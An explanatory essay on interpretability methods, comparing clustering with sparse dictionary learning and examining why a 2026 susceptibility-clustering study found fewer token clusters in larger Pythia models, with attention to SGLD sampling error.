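# Scaling interpretability to larger language models: why clusters may blur and when dictionary learning helps

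## Two ways to find structure in a language model: groups and sparse sums

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A language model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand, so researchers cannot read off what the model has learned and instead look for structure. One common approach sorts pieces of text into groups that the model handles alike. Another describes each piece of text as a sum of a few recurring components. Both have given readable results on small models, but much of their value depends on whether they also work on large ones.

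### From text to vectors

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces from a fixed list. The Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI, share a list of 50,304 tokens. Frequent strings tend to have their own token, so a full stop followed by a quotation mark can be one token. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens before a given position, called the *context*, to compute a probability for every token on the list. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, training covers every position in a passage at once (Chen and Murfet, 2025, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*), so the model learns to continue both short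 and long contexts.

The *loss* on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss by changing the model's *parameters*, or weights. The smallest Pythia model, Pythia-14M, has about 14 million parameters.

A transformer's weights are arranged in a stack of *layers*. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. A *component* is any such part with its own weights, such as an attention head. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation* at that layer. In Pythia-70M, this list has 512 entries at the main pathway between layers.

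In the line of code `print("done")`, the second quotation mark is a token that both closes a quotation and appears in code. It shares its closing role with the quotation mark at the end of a line of dialogue in a novel, and its setting with a semicolon in a computer program.

To compare this token with others, a researcher first has to turn it into a vector. The obvious choice is the activation. Another is the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss on this token changes as each parameter moves, and so has 14 million entries in Pythia-14M. A newer option is the *susceptibility vector*, which Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed for Pythia models at the research organisation Timaeus. It has one entry per component, or 32 for Pythia-14M. To estimate an entry, they sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measure how much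 changes tied to one component covary with changes in the loss on the chosen token. The entry describes how that component would respond if the token had slightly more weight in the training data. An activation at the quotation mark records what the network computes after reading the mark, while the gradient and the susceptibility vector concern how the network predicts the mark from the preceding text.

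The choice of vector doesn't determine the method of analysis. Gordon and colleagues cluster susceptibility vectors, and they describe earlier work by Michaud and co-authors that clustered gradients and found that most groups involved predicting the same token. Researchers have both clustered activations and broken them into sparse sums. Even for the same vectors, different methods can give very different results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) represents each sentence of a model's written reasoning by an average activation of 2,880 numbers from gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Its main analysis puts the sentences into 12 groups. HDBSCAN, a method that labels only points in dense regions, gave groups with better local separation but left out 77.1% of the sentences as noise. A finding of "no clear clusters" therefore depends on both the vector and the method,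 and is only indirect evidence about the model.

### Clustering: one label per token

Clustering puts vectors that lie close together under the same label. The textbook method is k-means. The researcher picks a number of groups $k$ and starts with $k$ centres. Each vector goes to its nearest centre, each centre moves to the average of the vectors that it has just received, and the two steps repeat until the labels settle. The procedure lowers the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

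$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in R_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of group $i$ and $R_i$ is the set of vectors with that label. Distance does all the work here. Anything that alters distances, such as a change in the scale of one coordinate, can alter the groups.

Other methods don't require every vector to belong to a cluster. Gordon and colleagues link each token to its nearest neighbours and search the resulting network for sets with few links to the outside, leaving isolated points and the dense middle of the data unlabelled. But no token gets more than one label, which loses information about tokens such as the closing quotation mark in `print("done")`. In Pythia-14M, the closing marks of ordinary prose fall into several clusters separate from the opening marks. Quotation marks in code and HTML fall mostly into another cluster, far from the closing marks on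 a map of the data. The mark in `print("done")` most likely belongs to that cluster, so its label would show that it is in code but not that it closes a quotation.

A toy calculation shows that such a choice can depend on how common other tokens are in the sample, even when the token itself stays the same. Let the first coordinate stand for "closing quote" and the second for "code". A closing quote in a novel is (1, 0), a semicolon in a program is (0, 1), and a closing quote in code is (1, 1). With three centres, k-means fits all of them perfectly. With two, it has to merge a pair, and (1, 1) is equally far from the other two points. If all three kinds of token are equally common, merging (1, 1) with either one gives the same error. If the other two kinds differ in frequency, the lowest total error comes from merging the closing quote in code with the rarer one.

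### Dictionary learning: a few atoms per token

Dictionary learning drops the single label. It searches for a set of directions, the *atoms*, such that each vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix $D$ and the weights for one token in a list $z$, the aim is $x \approx Dz$, usually with a constant vector $b$ added. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, writes the problem in a form that is, up to constants,

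$$\min_{D,\,b,\,z}\ \sum_{n} \Big( \lVert x_n - Dz_n - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z_n \rVert_1 \Big), \qquad z_n \ge 0, \quad \lVert d_i \rVert = 1$$

The squared error measures how far each reconstruction is from its vector $x_n$. The penalty adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ makes the sums shorter and the reconstructions worse. Each atom $d_i$ must have length 1, since otherwise one could lower the penalty by making the atoms longer and the weights smaller, without any gain in sparsity. When an atom has an interpretation, such as "closing quote", researchers call it a *feature*.

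In the toy example, two atoms are enough, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). The closing quote in code gets a weight of about 1 on each, so it shares one atom with the quotation mark in the novel and the other with the semicolon. Ten properties that can occur in any combination need only ten atoms, but keeping every combination apart by clustering can take up to 1,024 clusters. The atoms don't always divide so cleanly by property, however. If a third atom points along (1, 1), the closing quote in code needs a total weight of only 1.41 instead of 2, so giving the combination its own atom lowers the penalty. The researcher chooses how many atoms to allow, just as they choose $k$ in k-means.

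K-means is a special case of dictionary learning. Suppose that $z$ must have a single entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere. Then $Dz$ is one column of $D$, and the error is the squared distance between the vector and that column. The penalty, the constant vector and the unit-length rule no longer serve a purpose, and without them the objective is the k-means sum above. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) treats k-means as this special case, in which each sample uses one atom with a coefficient of 1. Clustering therefore restricts each token to one atom and does not let the amount of that atom vary.

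*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) compares how finely sparse dictionaries and k-means divide the space. If each vector may use $K$ atoms out of $d$, a dictionary creates as many regions as there are ways to choose $K$ atoms. With 100 atoms and two per vector, that makes 4,950 regions, while k-means with 100 centres has 100. The paper also fits both kinds of model to 100 points in the plane drawn from three clusters. The sparse dictionary had lower error than k-means, but higher error than a hybrid that starts from k-means and adds a separate straight-line correction inside each group. However, the hybrid's corrections have no common meaning across groups. A dictionary gives up some accuracy so that "closing quote" can be the same direction whether the token appears in a novel or in a program.

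### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The toy example had as many atoms as coordinates. Dictionaries for language models usually have many more atoms, because of the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these directions to store the extra features, but the features then interfere with each other. When one is active, its neighbours appear to be slightly active too. The network can tolerate this interference if each feature is rare, because few are then active at the same time.

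Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a very small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network is trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. Its final step, called a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. When the features are active most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.31, so a fully active feature also produces a false signal of about a third of its strength in each neighbouring feature. The ReLU can filter out most of this signal.

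Whether features overlap depends on the network's width as well as on sparsity. In the same kind of toy model, with features of equal importance, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) separates three regimes. In the first, the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, so they need not overlap. In the second, it represents more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out. In the third, it represents every feature, all of them crowded together. These results come from small artificial networks with synthetic data, and how far they carry over to language models has to be tested.

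If superposition does occur in a language model, single neurons (the individual entries of an activation inside an MLP block) will look muddled. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, report a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To pull such mixtures apart they used a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that performs dictionary learning on activations. It has two parts:

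$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, computes how much of each atom the activation contains, and its ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder, on the right, holds the atoms as the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds them in those amounts to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training lowers the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus the penalty on $z$. Some later designs omit the penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero. The code of a sparse autoencoder is often far longer than the input, unlike the compressed code of an ordinary autoencoder, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one token. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers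 each, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms.

An SAE only approximates ideal dictionary learning, which searches for the best $z$ for each vector separately. The SAE's encoder has to produce $z$ in one multiplication and one cut-off, which Dorrell describes as an extra constraint on what the dictionary can learn. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limit because the autoencoder can handle very large datasets, and because a more powerful search might find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot use, since it also works by multiplications and cut-offs.

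### Two meanings of "mode"

The word *mode* has two meanings in this literature, which can cause confusion. Chen and Murfet, and later Gordon and colleagues, use it for a pattern in the data that links a kind of context to a kind of next token. An informal example is that an opening quotation mark is eventually followed by a closing one. The formal definition comes from a matrix decomposition of the next-token probabilities. These patterns exist in the text whether or not anyone trains a model on it. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, use the word in its statistical sense, a peak of a probability distribution. Their modes are places where a model's activations crowd together, and they treat "clusters", "density peaks" and "probability modes" as synonyms.

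"Density peak" is the safer name for such a crowded place, because peaks do not always match patterns in the data one to one. A pattern may leave no peak if the model has not learned to respond to it, and several patterns may together determine the position of a single peak, as they would for closing quotes in code. In the theory of Gordon and colleagues, every susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to many modes, and a cluster forms where one of them dominates. If only a few modes matter for each token, this sum is close to the form that dictionary learning assumes.

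Model size matters for both methods. A larger model usually has longer activation vectors and more components, and it may respond to patterns that a small model misses. Clustering depends on tokens of one kind staying closer to each other than to everything else, while dictionary learning depends on each vector staying close to a sum of a few dictionary entries. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in the larger Pythia models than in the smallest, and suggested that a dictionary might recover more of the structure.

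## The drop in clusters from Pythia-14M to Pythia-1.4B

Gordon and colleagues released their study in January 2026 and later presented it as a poster at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. The same procedure found between 241 and 358 in each of five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The procedure starts with random changes to a model's weights and ends with a search through a graph. Model size can affect the count at several steps, so it helps to understand the procedure before drawing conclusions from the drop.

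### What one entry of a susceptibility vector measures

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics. A weak magnetic field changes a material's magnetisation in proportion to the field's strength, and physicists use the constant of proportionality to learn about the material's inner structure. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the idea to neural networks. Here, a small change in the data replaces the field, and the response is a change in one component of the network.

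Training leaves a network with a single set of weights, $w^*$. To find out how these would respond to different data, one could train the network again, but that is expensive and noisy. Baker and colleagues instead consider a cloud of weights around $w^*$, called the *localized posterior*. It gives each set of weights $w$ a probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

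where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on a sample of $n$ tokens. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly a high loss counts against a set of weights, and $\gamma$ does the same for distance from the trained weights. A sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws weights from this distribution by taking gradient steps with added noise.

Now give one token $y$ after a context $x$ slightly more weight in the data, so that the mixture is $1-h$ parts ordinary text and $h$ parts this token. If $L$ is the average loss on ordinary text and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on the token, the average loss on the mixture is $L + h(\ell_{xy} - L)$. The posterior shifts towards weights that predict the token well. For any quantity $\phi(w)$, differentiating its average under the posterior gives

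$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi\rangle\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\Big(\langle\phi\,(\ell_{xy}-L)\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\,\langle\ell_{xy}-L\rangle\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is a covariance. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the definition of the per-token susceptibility of a component $C$:

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

So there is no need to alter the data at all, because draws from the ordinary posterior are enough.

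The quantity $\phi_C$ is called the *observable*, and it describes the component. Write $u$ for all the weights outside $C$ and $u^*$ for their trained values. Then

$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big]$$

The factor $\delta$ is zero unless every weight outside the component keeps its trained value, so $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss from changing $C$ alone. The other quantity, $\ell_{xy}-L$, is high when the changed weights predict this token worse than text in general. The minus sign comes from the posterior, which assigns lower probability to weights with higher loss.

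For example, suppose there are two draws in which only one attention head differs from the trained network. In the first, the average loss is unchanged, and the loss on one closing quotation mark is 0.1 above the average. In the second, the average loss has risen by 0.02, and the loss on the mark is 0.5 above the average. The mean of the products is 0.005 and the product of the means is 0.003, so the covariance is 0.002 and the susceptibility is −0.002.

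Baker and colleagues read a negative value as *expression*. Damage to the head makes the model worse overall and also makes the quotation mark less likely, as expected if the head helps to predict it. They read a positive value as *suppression*, because the same damage makes the token more likely. The component may favour a different continuation, or it may only make this one less likely. These readings apply after subtracting each component's mean over all tokens. The subtraction also cancels the contribution of $L$ in the second factor, since the covariance of $\phi_C$ with $L$ is the same for every token.

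Baker and colleagues tried the method on a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The method separated the heads that continue repeated sequences from those that deal with common short phrases. They also checked that the susceptibilities were not just an indirect measure of how hard each token is to predict. The susceptibilities correlated very weakly with the tokens' losses and with the change in loss after removing a head.

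### From 780,000 vectors to a graph

For the Pythia models, Gordon and colleagues took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, the text collection these models were trained on. The parts include program code, patents, court opinions, medical papers, emails from the energy company Enron, and mathematics exercises that a computer program generated from templates. Because each part contributes equally, one token in thirteen comes from the exercises, and many of the clusters concern them. The number of clusters therefore depends on the choice of text as well as on the model. However, all six models received the same tokens, so the choice of text cannot explain why their cluster counts differ.

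The raw vectors are poorly suited to measuring distances because some components have much larger values than others and many components rise and fall together. The first correction rescales each column of the data, which holds one component's values for all tokens, to mean zero and standard deviation one. The second subtracts the mean of each row, which holds one token's vector, from every entry in that row.

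The row correction discards the overall level of a token's response and keeps its pattern across components. With three components, the vectors (2, 2, 5) and (−1, −1, 2) both become (−1, −1, 2). The level is worth discarding because in Pythia-14M the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most, accounts for 71% of the variance and would otherwise dominate the distances. Gordon and colleagues describe the row correction as equivalent to removing this direction, which is exactly true only if the direction gives all components equal weight.

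Next, they link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The strength of a link between tokens with vectors $x$ and $y$ is

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}\right)$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its own 45th neighbour. If two tokens have the same $\sigma$, a link of that length has strength 0.37, and a link half as long has strength 0.78. These weights are *self-tuning*, which means that each token's surroundings set the scale. A token in a thinly populated region can still have strong links. If every distance in the data doubled, all the weights would stay the same.

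A larger model's vectors have more entries, so the points usually lie further apart, but increasing every distance by the same factor doesn't change the graph. The graph depends only on relative distances, meaning which tokens are neighbours and how much closer the near ones are than the far ones.

### How the search finds a cluster

The search looks for sets with few links to the outside, and *conductance* puts a number on this. For a set $S$ of tokens, with $\bar S$ for all the others,

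$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\ \mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links between $S$ and the rest. The *volume* of a set is the sum of its members' total link strengths, so a link between two members counts twice. Conductance runs from 0, for a set with no links to the outside, to 1, for a set with no links inside.

In a small example, six tokens form two triangles, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, with one further link between C and D. Every link has strength 1. The set {A, B, C} has one outgoing link. A and B have two links each and C has three, so the set's volume is 7, and the volume of the other triangle is also 7. The conductance of {A, B, C} is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14. The pair {A, B} has two outgoing links and a volume of 4, so its conductance is 0.5. The pair {A, D} has no internal link, so its conductance is 1.

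There are too many possible sets of 780,000 tokens to test them all, so Gordon and colleagues adapted a method that starts from one randomly chosen token, the *seed*, and searches only its surroundings. The method is based on a random walk that moves from token to token along the links, follows strong links more often than weak ones, and jumps back to the seed with probability 0.001 at each step. A token's *personalised PageRank* is the share of time the walk spends there. It is a variant of the score that Google first used to rank web pages. An approximation cuts off very low scores, so only about 10,000 tokens around the seed get a rank.

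The method then computes the conductance of the first token in the ranking, the first two, the first three, and so on. Suppose the seed in the small graph is A and the ranking is alphabetical. The conductance is 1 for {A}, 0.5 for {A, B} and 0.14 for {A, B, C}. It rises to 0.5 with D added and to 1 with E added. The triangle {A, B, C} has the lowest conductance, so the method returns the triangle as a candidate cluster.

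Most tokens lie in one large, dense cloud, which Gordon and colleagues call the main body, so most seeds fall there at first. Around a seed in its interior, the ranked tokens form roughly a ball. As the ball grows, its volume increases faster than the number of links through its surface, so the conductance keeps falling until the ranking ends. The best set is then nearly everything the walk reached. If that set contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the search rejects it and removes all the ranked tokens from the list of possible seeds. After many such rejections, the main body has been removed from the list, and the remaining seeds are in the outlying parts, where the clusters are.

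If the best set has fewer than 20 tokens, the search treats the seed as an isolated point and removes only the seed from the list. Otherwise, it records the set as a cluster and removes all its members. The search ends when fewer than 0.1% of the tokens (780) remain.

Two details of this procedure affect what the counts mean. First, the study mentions a conductance threshold in its limitations, but neither its pseudocode nor its list of settings includes one. As published, the search accepts a set based on its size and the shape of the conductance curve, with no fixed limit on the conductance itself. Second, the search can miss groups that lie close to the main body. A walk that starts in such a group can leak into the dense region, and the lowest conductance may then be that of the whole reachable area, which the search discards. The group's tokens can also be ruled out as seeds if a walk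 from inside the main body reaches them first. If groups lie somewhat closer to the rest of the data in a larger model, the number of clusters could fall sharply even though tokens of the same kind still tend to be neighbours.

### What the 510 clusters contain

The clusters in Pythia-14M separate tokens by their function. Asterisks that mean multiplication, as in `3*4`, fall into two clusters full of mathematics, while asterisks that mark italics in Markdown fall into a different one. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall into different clusters, and one of the closing clusters includes tokens that combine the mark with a comma or a full stop. The digits "00" belong to one cluster when they are the minutes in a time and to another when they are part of a hexadecimal number.

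Other clusters group different tokens together. One contains the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign. Another contains "thus", "therefore" and "hence". There are also clusters for fixed phrases, such as "States" after "United", and sets of clusters that follow each other in a text. In HTML, separate clusters cover a tag's opening bracket, name, attributes and closing bracket. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that even their most abstract examples are quite low-level. Nearly all of them concern grammar, punctuation, layout or notation, as one would expect from such a small model.

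The clusters vary greatly in size. One for dashes has 60 tokens, and one for prepositions has 7,071. The average is 976, so if none overlap, the 510 clusters hold about 498,000 tokens, or 64% of the sample.

Some of the 510 clusters share the same pattern. Four contain the word "and" in lists or technical prose, and all four match the same sparse autoencoder feature. Two contain the 24-space indentation of tables in medical papers, and two more contain the same separator between comments on a discussion site. Part of the reason may be that the walk ranks only about 10,000 tokens, so a pattern with more examples than that has to span several clusters. A drop in the number of clusters can therefore mean that a model responds to fewer patterns or that the search split the same patterns into fewer clusters.

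A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. One cluster in the published list has no description, and another has only the words "Not clear". The researchers also looked at longer passages to check whether the tokens in a cluster fit its theme. The main text refers to 30 randomly selected clusters, but the appendix shows 30 samples from each of twelve clusters, only some of which were picked at random. The researchers chose others because they contained an unusual variety of tokens or were good examples of a pattern in meaning or grammar.

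In seven of the twelve clusters, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the samples fitted the theme. The weakest was a cluster of capital letters in names and abbreviations, where 15 of 27 samples clearly matched after the researchers set aside three doubtful ones. This was a hard case because they had selected it for its variety. Twelve clusters are only 2% of the total, but the reader can judge the rest from the full list of descriptions, most of which are specific enough for errors to be visible. Sparse autoencoder features matched about half of the clusters, which adds some independent support.

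### The counts in larger models

Gordon and colleagues then repeated the analysis on five larger models from the same family, with these results:

| Model | Clusters | Components |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

The drop is large but not steady. Pythia-31M, the next model up, has 30% fewer clusters than Pythia-14M. The count falls to half of Pythia-14M's at 70 million parameters, rises somewhat at 160 million, and is slightly below half in the two largest models.

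The main text defines a component as an attention head, and the appendix gives the number of columns in the data as the number of layers times the number of heads per layer, but the counts in the table's last column are higher. Pythia-160M, for example, has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 components, not the 158 listed. The counts fit if one adds an MLP block for each layer and two more components. For Pythia-160M, the sum is then $144 + 12 + 2 = 158$. Pythia-14M has 6 layers of 4 heads, which gives $24 + 6 + 2 = 32$. The two models with 56 components have 6 layers of 8 heads, which gives $48 + 6 + 2 = 56$, and the two largest models have 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives $384 + 24 + 2 = 410$. The two extra components are most likely the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vectors into predictions.

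The length of a susceptibility vector does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Pythia-1.4B has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-410M, and its extra parameters make each component larger without adding new ones.

Each count comes from a single analysis, and the study gives no range. The sampler and the choice of seeds are both random, so a second run would probably give a somewhat different number. The small difference between 241 and 249 may well be due to chance. The gap between 510 and all the other counts is harder to attribute to chance, but only repeated runs could show how much the numbers vary. Those would take a lot of computing, since the two largest models each used 40 Nvidia H200 processors and an analysis took up to five days.

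The clusters in the larger models were as readable as those in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues call them highly coherent and report that almost all corresponded to a recognisable pattern in the text. Most of these patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M, which is a little surprising, because one might expect a model with a hundred times as many parameters to show new and more abstract groups. However, the paper includes the full list of clusters and the scored samples only for Pythia-14M, so readers cannot check which patterns are missing from the larger models or how many new ones there are.

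### Testing the small model's clusters in larger models

If the larger models produce fewer clusters, they may have stopped treating certain tokens alike, or the search may have missed groups that are still there. Gordon and colleagues tested this with the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M. They kept each cluster's members fixed, built a graph from a larger model's susceptibility vectors, and computed the cluster's conductance on that graph. This test requires no search because the clusters are already known.

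In all five larger models, the small model's clusters had conductance well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. If a random set has a share $p$ of the total volume, about $1-p$ of its links lead outside it. For a set of average size, 976 tokens out of 780,000, this comes to 0.999. So the tokens that were grouped together in the small model remain neighbours far more often than chance would allow, even in the model with 1.4 billion parameters. Two-dimensional maps of the data also show similar broad regions in all six models, such as the separation of spaces and line breaks from words, though the details differ.

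The result makes it unlikely that the missing clusters were accidents of Pythia-14M, but it does not show that they are still clusters in the larger models. A conductance below 1 is easy to reach. In the small graph, the pair {A, B} had a conductance of 0.5, yet the search did not choose it because the triangle's conductance was lower. The search could likewise miss an old cluster that kept half of its links inside while the other half now leads into the main body, and this may have happened in the larger models.

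Random sets are also a weak baseline because many of the clusters consist almost entirely of one token, such as the opening parenthesis. If a larger model placed all opening parentheses near each other regardless of their function, each of the original parenthesis clusters would still score below 1. A harder test would compare each cluster with a random set of occurrences of the same token. This would show, for example, whether the larger models separate asterisks used for multiplication from those used for italics.

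### The limits and the suggested causes

Gordon and colleagues note that their models all come from one family and were trained on the same collection of text, so other models may behave differently. The clusters also depend on settings such as the number of neighbours. The researchers found the results robust to reasonable changes in these settings but give no figures, and it is unclear whether they tried such changes on the larger models. A setting that suits 32 components may not suit 410. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model, and even Pythia-1.4B is very small by 2026 standards. The researchers plan to improve their data collection and analysis, and they hope the larger models will then yield clusters of similar or higher quality.

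In a single sentence, they offer three possible causes for the drop. The first is the "increased difficulty sampling higher-dimensional parameter spaces". If the sampler explores the weights around a large model less well, every covariance contains more error, and the vectors of similar tokens drift apart. The second is "noisier Euclidean metrics in higher dimensions". Each entry could be as accurate as before, but a distance that adds up hundreds of entries would separate near tokens from far ones less reliably. The third is that "larger models respond to more modes", meaning more of the patterns that link contexts to next tokens. A token's vector would then mix more responses, and fewer tokens would have one dominant pattern.

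The researchers did not test these explanations against each other, and all of them could be true at once. Better or longer sampling would address sampling errors, while unreliable distances would require a different way of comparing vectors. If the vectors are mixtures of many responses, more accurate measurements would not bring the clusters back. Dictionary learning on the susceptibility vectors, which the researchers suggest, could help most in that case.

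## The sampling explanation: measurements worsen as parameters multiply

Even if Pythia-1.4B treats as many groups of tokens alike as Pythia-14M does, its cluster count could be lower. Sampling errors could scatter the vectors of similar tokens, and the search may then miss the groups. If so, the larger models still contain the missing clusters, and a better sampler would recover them.

Sampling is also the hardest step in the procedure to verify. Anyone with the vectors can rebuild the graph and rerun the search, but the draws can't be checked against the exact localized posterior because there is no way to compute it for a language model.

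### How the sampler moves

SGLD starts from the trained weights $w^*$ and takes many small steps. At each step it computes the average loss $L_B$ on a small random batch of text and moves the weights to

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Big] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one per weight. The first term in the brackets lowers the loss, and the second brings the weights back towards $w^*$. On their own, these terms would lead to a single point and stop there. The noise keeps the weights moving, so that over a long run they should visit each region about as often as the localized posterior prescribes.

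The step size $\epsilon$ is a compromise. Large steps overshoot where the loss is steep, and the loss can then keep rising as the chain continues. With small steps, the weights hardly change between recorded draws.

The inverse temperature $n\beta$ and the localization strength $\gamma$ determine the distribution itself. Take one direction in weight space along which the loss rises as $\frac{1}{2}\mu u^2$, where $u$ is the distance from the trained weights and $\mu$ is the curvature. The variance of the draws along this direction is

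$$\frac{1}{\gamma + n\beta\,\mu}$$

If $n\beta\mu$ is far below $\gamma$, the draws spread out almost as they would without any data. If it is far above $\gamma$, the loss keeps the draws close to the trained value. The posterior differs from a round cloud only because of directions in which the loss has a noticeable effect.

Gordon and colleagues also use a *preconditioner*, which gives each weight its own step size. Without one, the steepest directions limit the step size for the whole network, and the weights barely move along the flat ones. Their preconditioner comes from RMSProp, a common training method that keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where recent gradients were large. The noise has to shrink by the square root of the same factor to keep the chain's target distribution roughly the same.

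### The same number of draws for every model

Gordon and colleagues ran 4 chains for each of the six models and recorded 100 draws from each chain. Every run used batches of 16, a step size of 0.00001 and a localization strength of 300. The inverse temperature was 3 for the four smaller models and 10 for the two largest, and the number of steps between draws also varied.

With $\gamma = 300$, the localization term alone gives each weight a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058. For $N$ weights, the typical distance from the trained network is then $0.058\sqrt{N}$, which gives the last column of this table:

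| Model | Inverse temperature | Steps between draws | Steps per chain | Distance under localization alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-14M | 3 | 55 | 5,500 | 216 |
| Pythia-31M | 3 | 120 | 12,000 | 321 |
| Pythia-70M | 3 | 200 | 20,000 | 483 |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 140 | 14,000 | 730 |
| Pythia-410M | 10 | 160 | 16,000 | 1,169 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 160 | 16,000 | 2,160 |

Nearly all draws would lie at almost exactly this distance. For Pythia-14M, the standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.04. The sampler would therefore never draw a network close to the trained one, and its draws would be about ten times as far away in the largest model as in the smallest.

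These distances leave out the preconditioner and the loss, which constrains some directions more than others. They also let all the weights vary, whereas the observable $\phi_C$ concerns changes to a single component. But even a single attention head or MLP block has far more weights in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-14M.

### What 400 draws can measure

The random error of a covariance estimate depends on the number of independent draws and on how much the two quantities vary. It does not depend directly on the number of weights, and a greater distance does not by itself make an estimate less accurate. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation. With 400 independent draws, a correlation close to zero has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05, so an estimate of a true correlation of 0.1 would typically fall between 0.05 and 0.15. This precision is enough to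 detect a strong response, but many of the weaker entries in a vector would be mostly noise.

The draws from one chain are not independent, so the real error is larger. In plain SGLD with the localization term alone, each step keeps $1-\epsilon\gamma/2$ of the current displacement, which is 99.85% at these settings. This leaves 92% after 55 steps and 74% after 200. For a quantity that varies in proportion to the weights, the 400 draws for Pythia-14M would then be equivalent to only about 16 independent ones, and those for Pythia-70M to about 60. The standard errors would be 0.25 and 0.13, respectively.

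This calculation leaves out the same two influences as the distances do, and the preconditioner could change the numbers a lot. If the numbers are roughly right, though, they count against the sampling explanation. The model with the most clusters had the shortest chains and the most repetitive draws, while Pythia-70M, with the longest chains, produced only 254 clusters. If draws in the larger models are more repetitive after all, the loss or the preconditioner must be slowing the chains down there.

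Some of the error also cancels. The same draws presumably serve all 780,000 tokens, since separate chains for each token would be far too expensive. For two tokens with losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the difference between the estimates for component $C$ is then

$$\hat\chi^C_1 - \hat\chi^C_2 = -\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_1 - \ell_2\big]$$

where the hats mark estimates from the draws. If the two losses rise and fall together in every draw, $\ell_1 - \ell_2$ barely varies. Both estimates may be wrong, but they are wrong by almost the same amount, and the tokens stay neighbours. Random error separates two tokens only to the extent that their losses vary independently. It should therefore damage loose groups, such as prepositions in varied sentences, more than tight ones, such as the same bracket in the same kind of formula.

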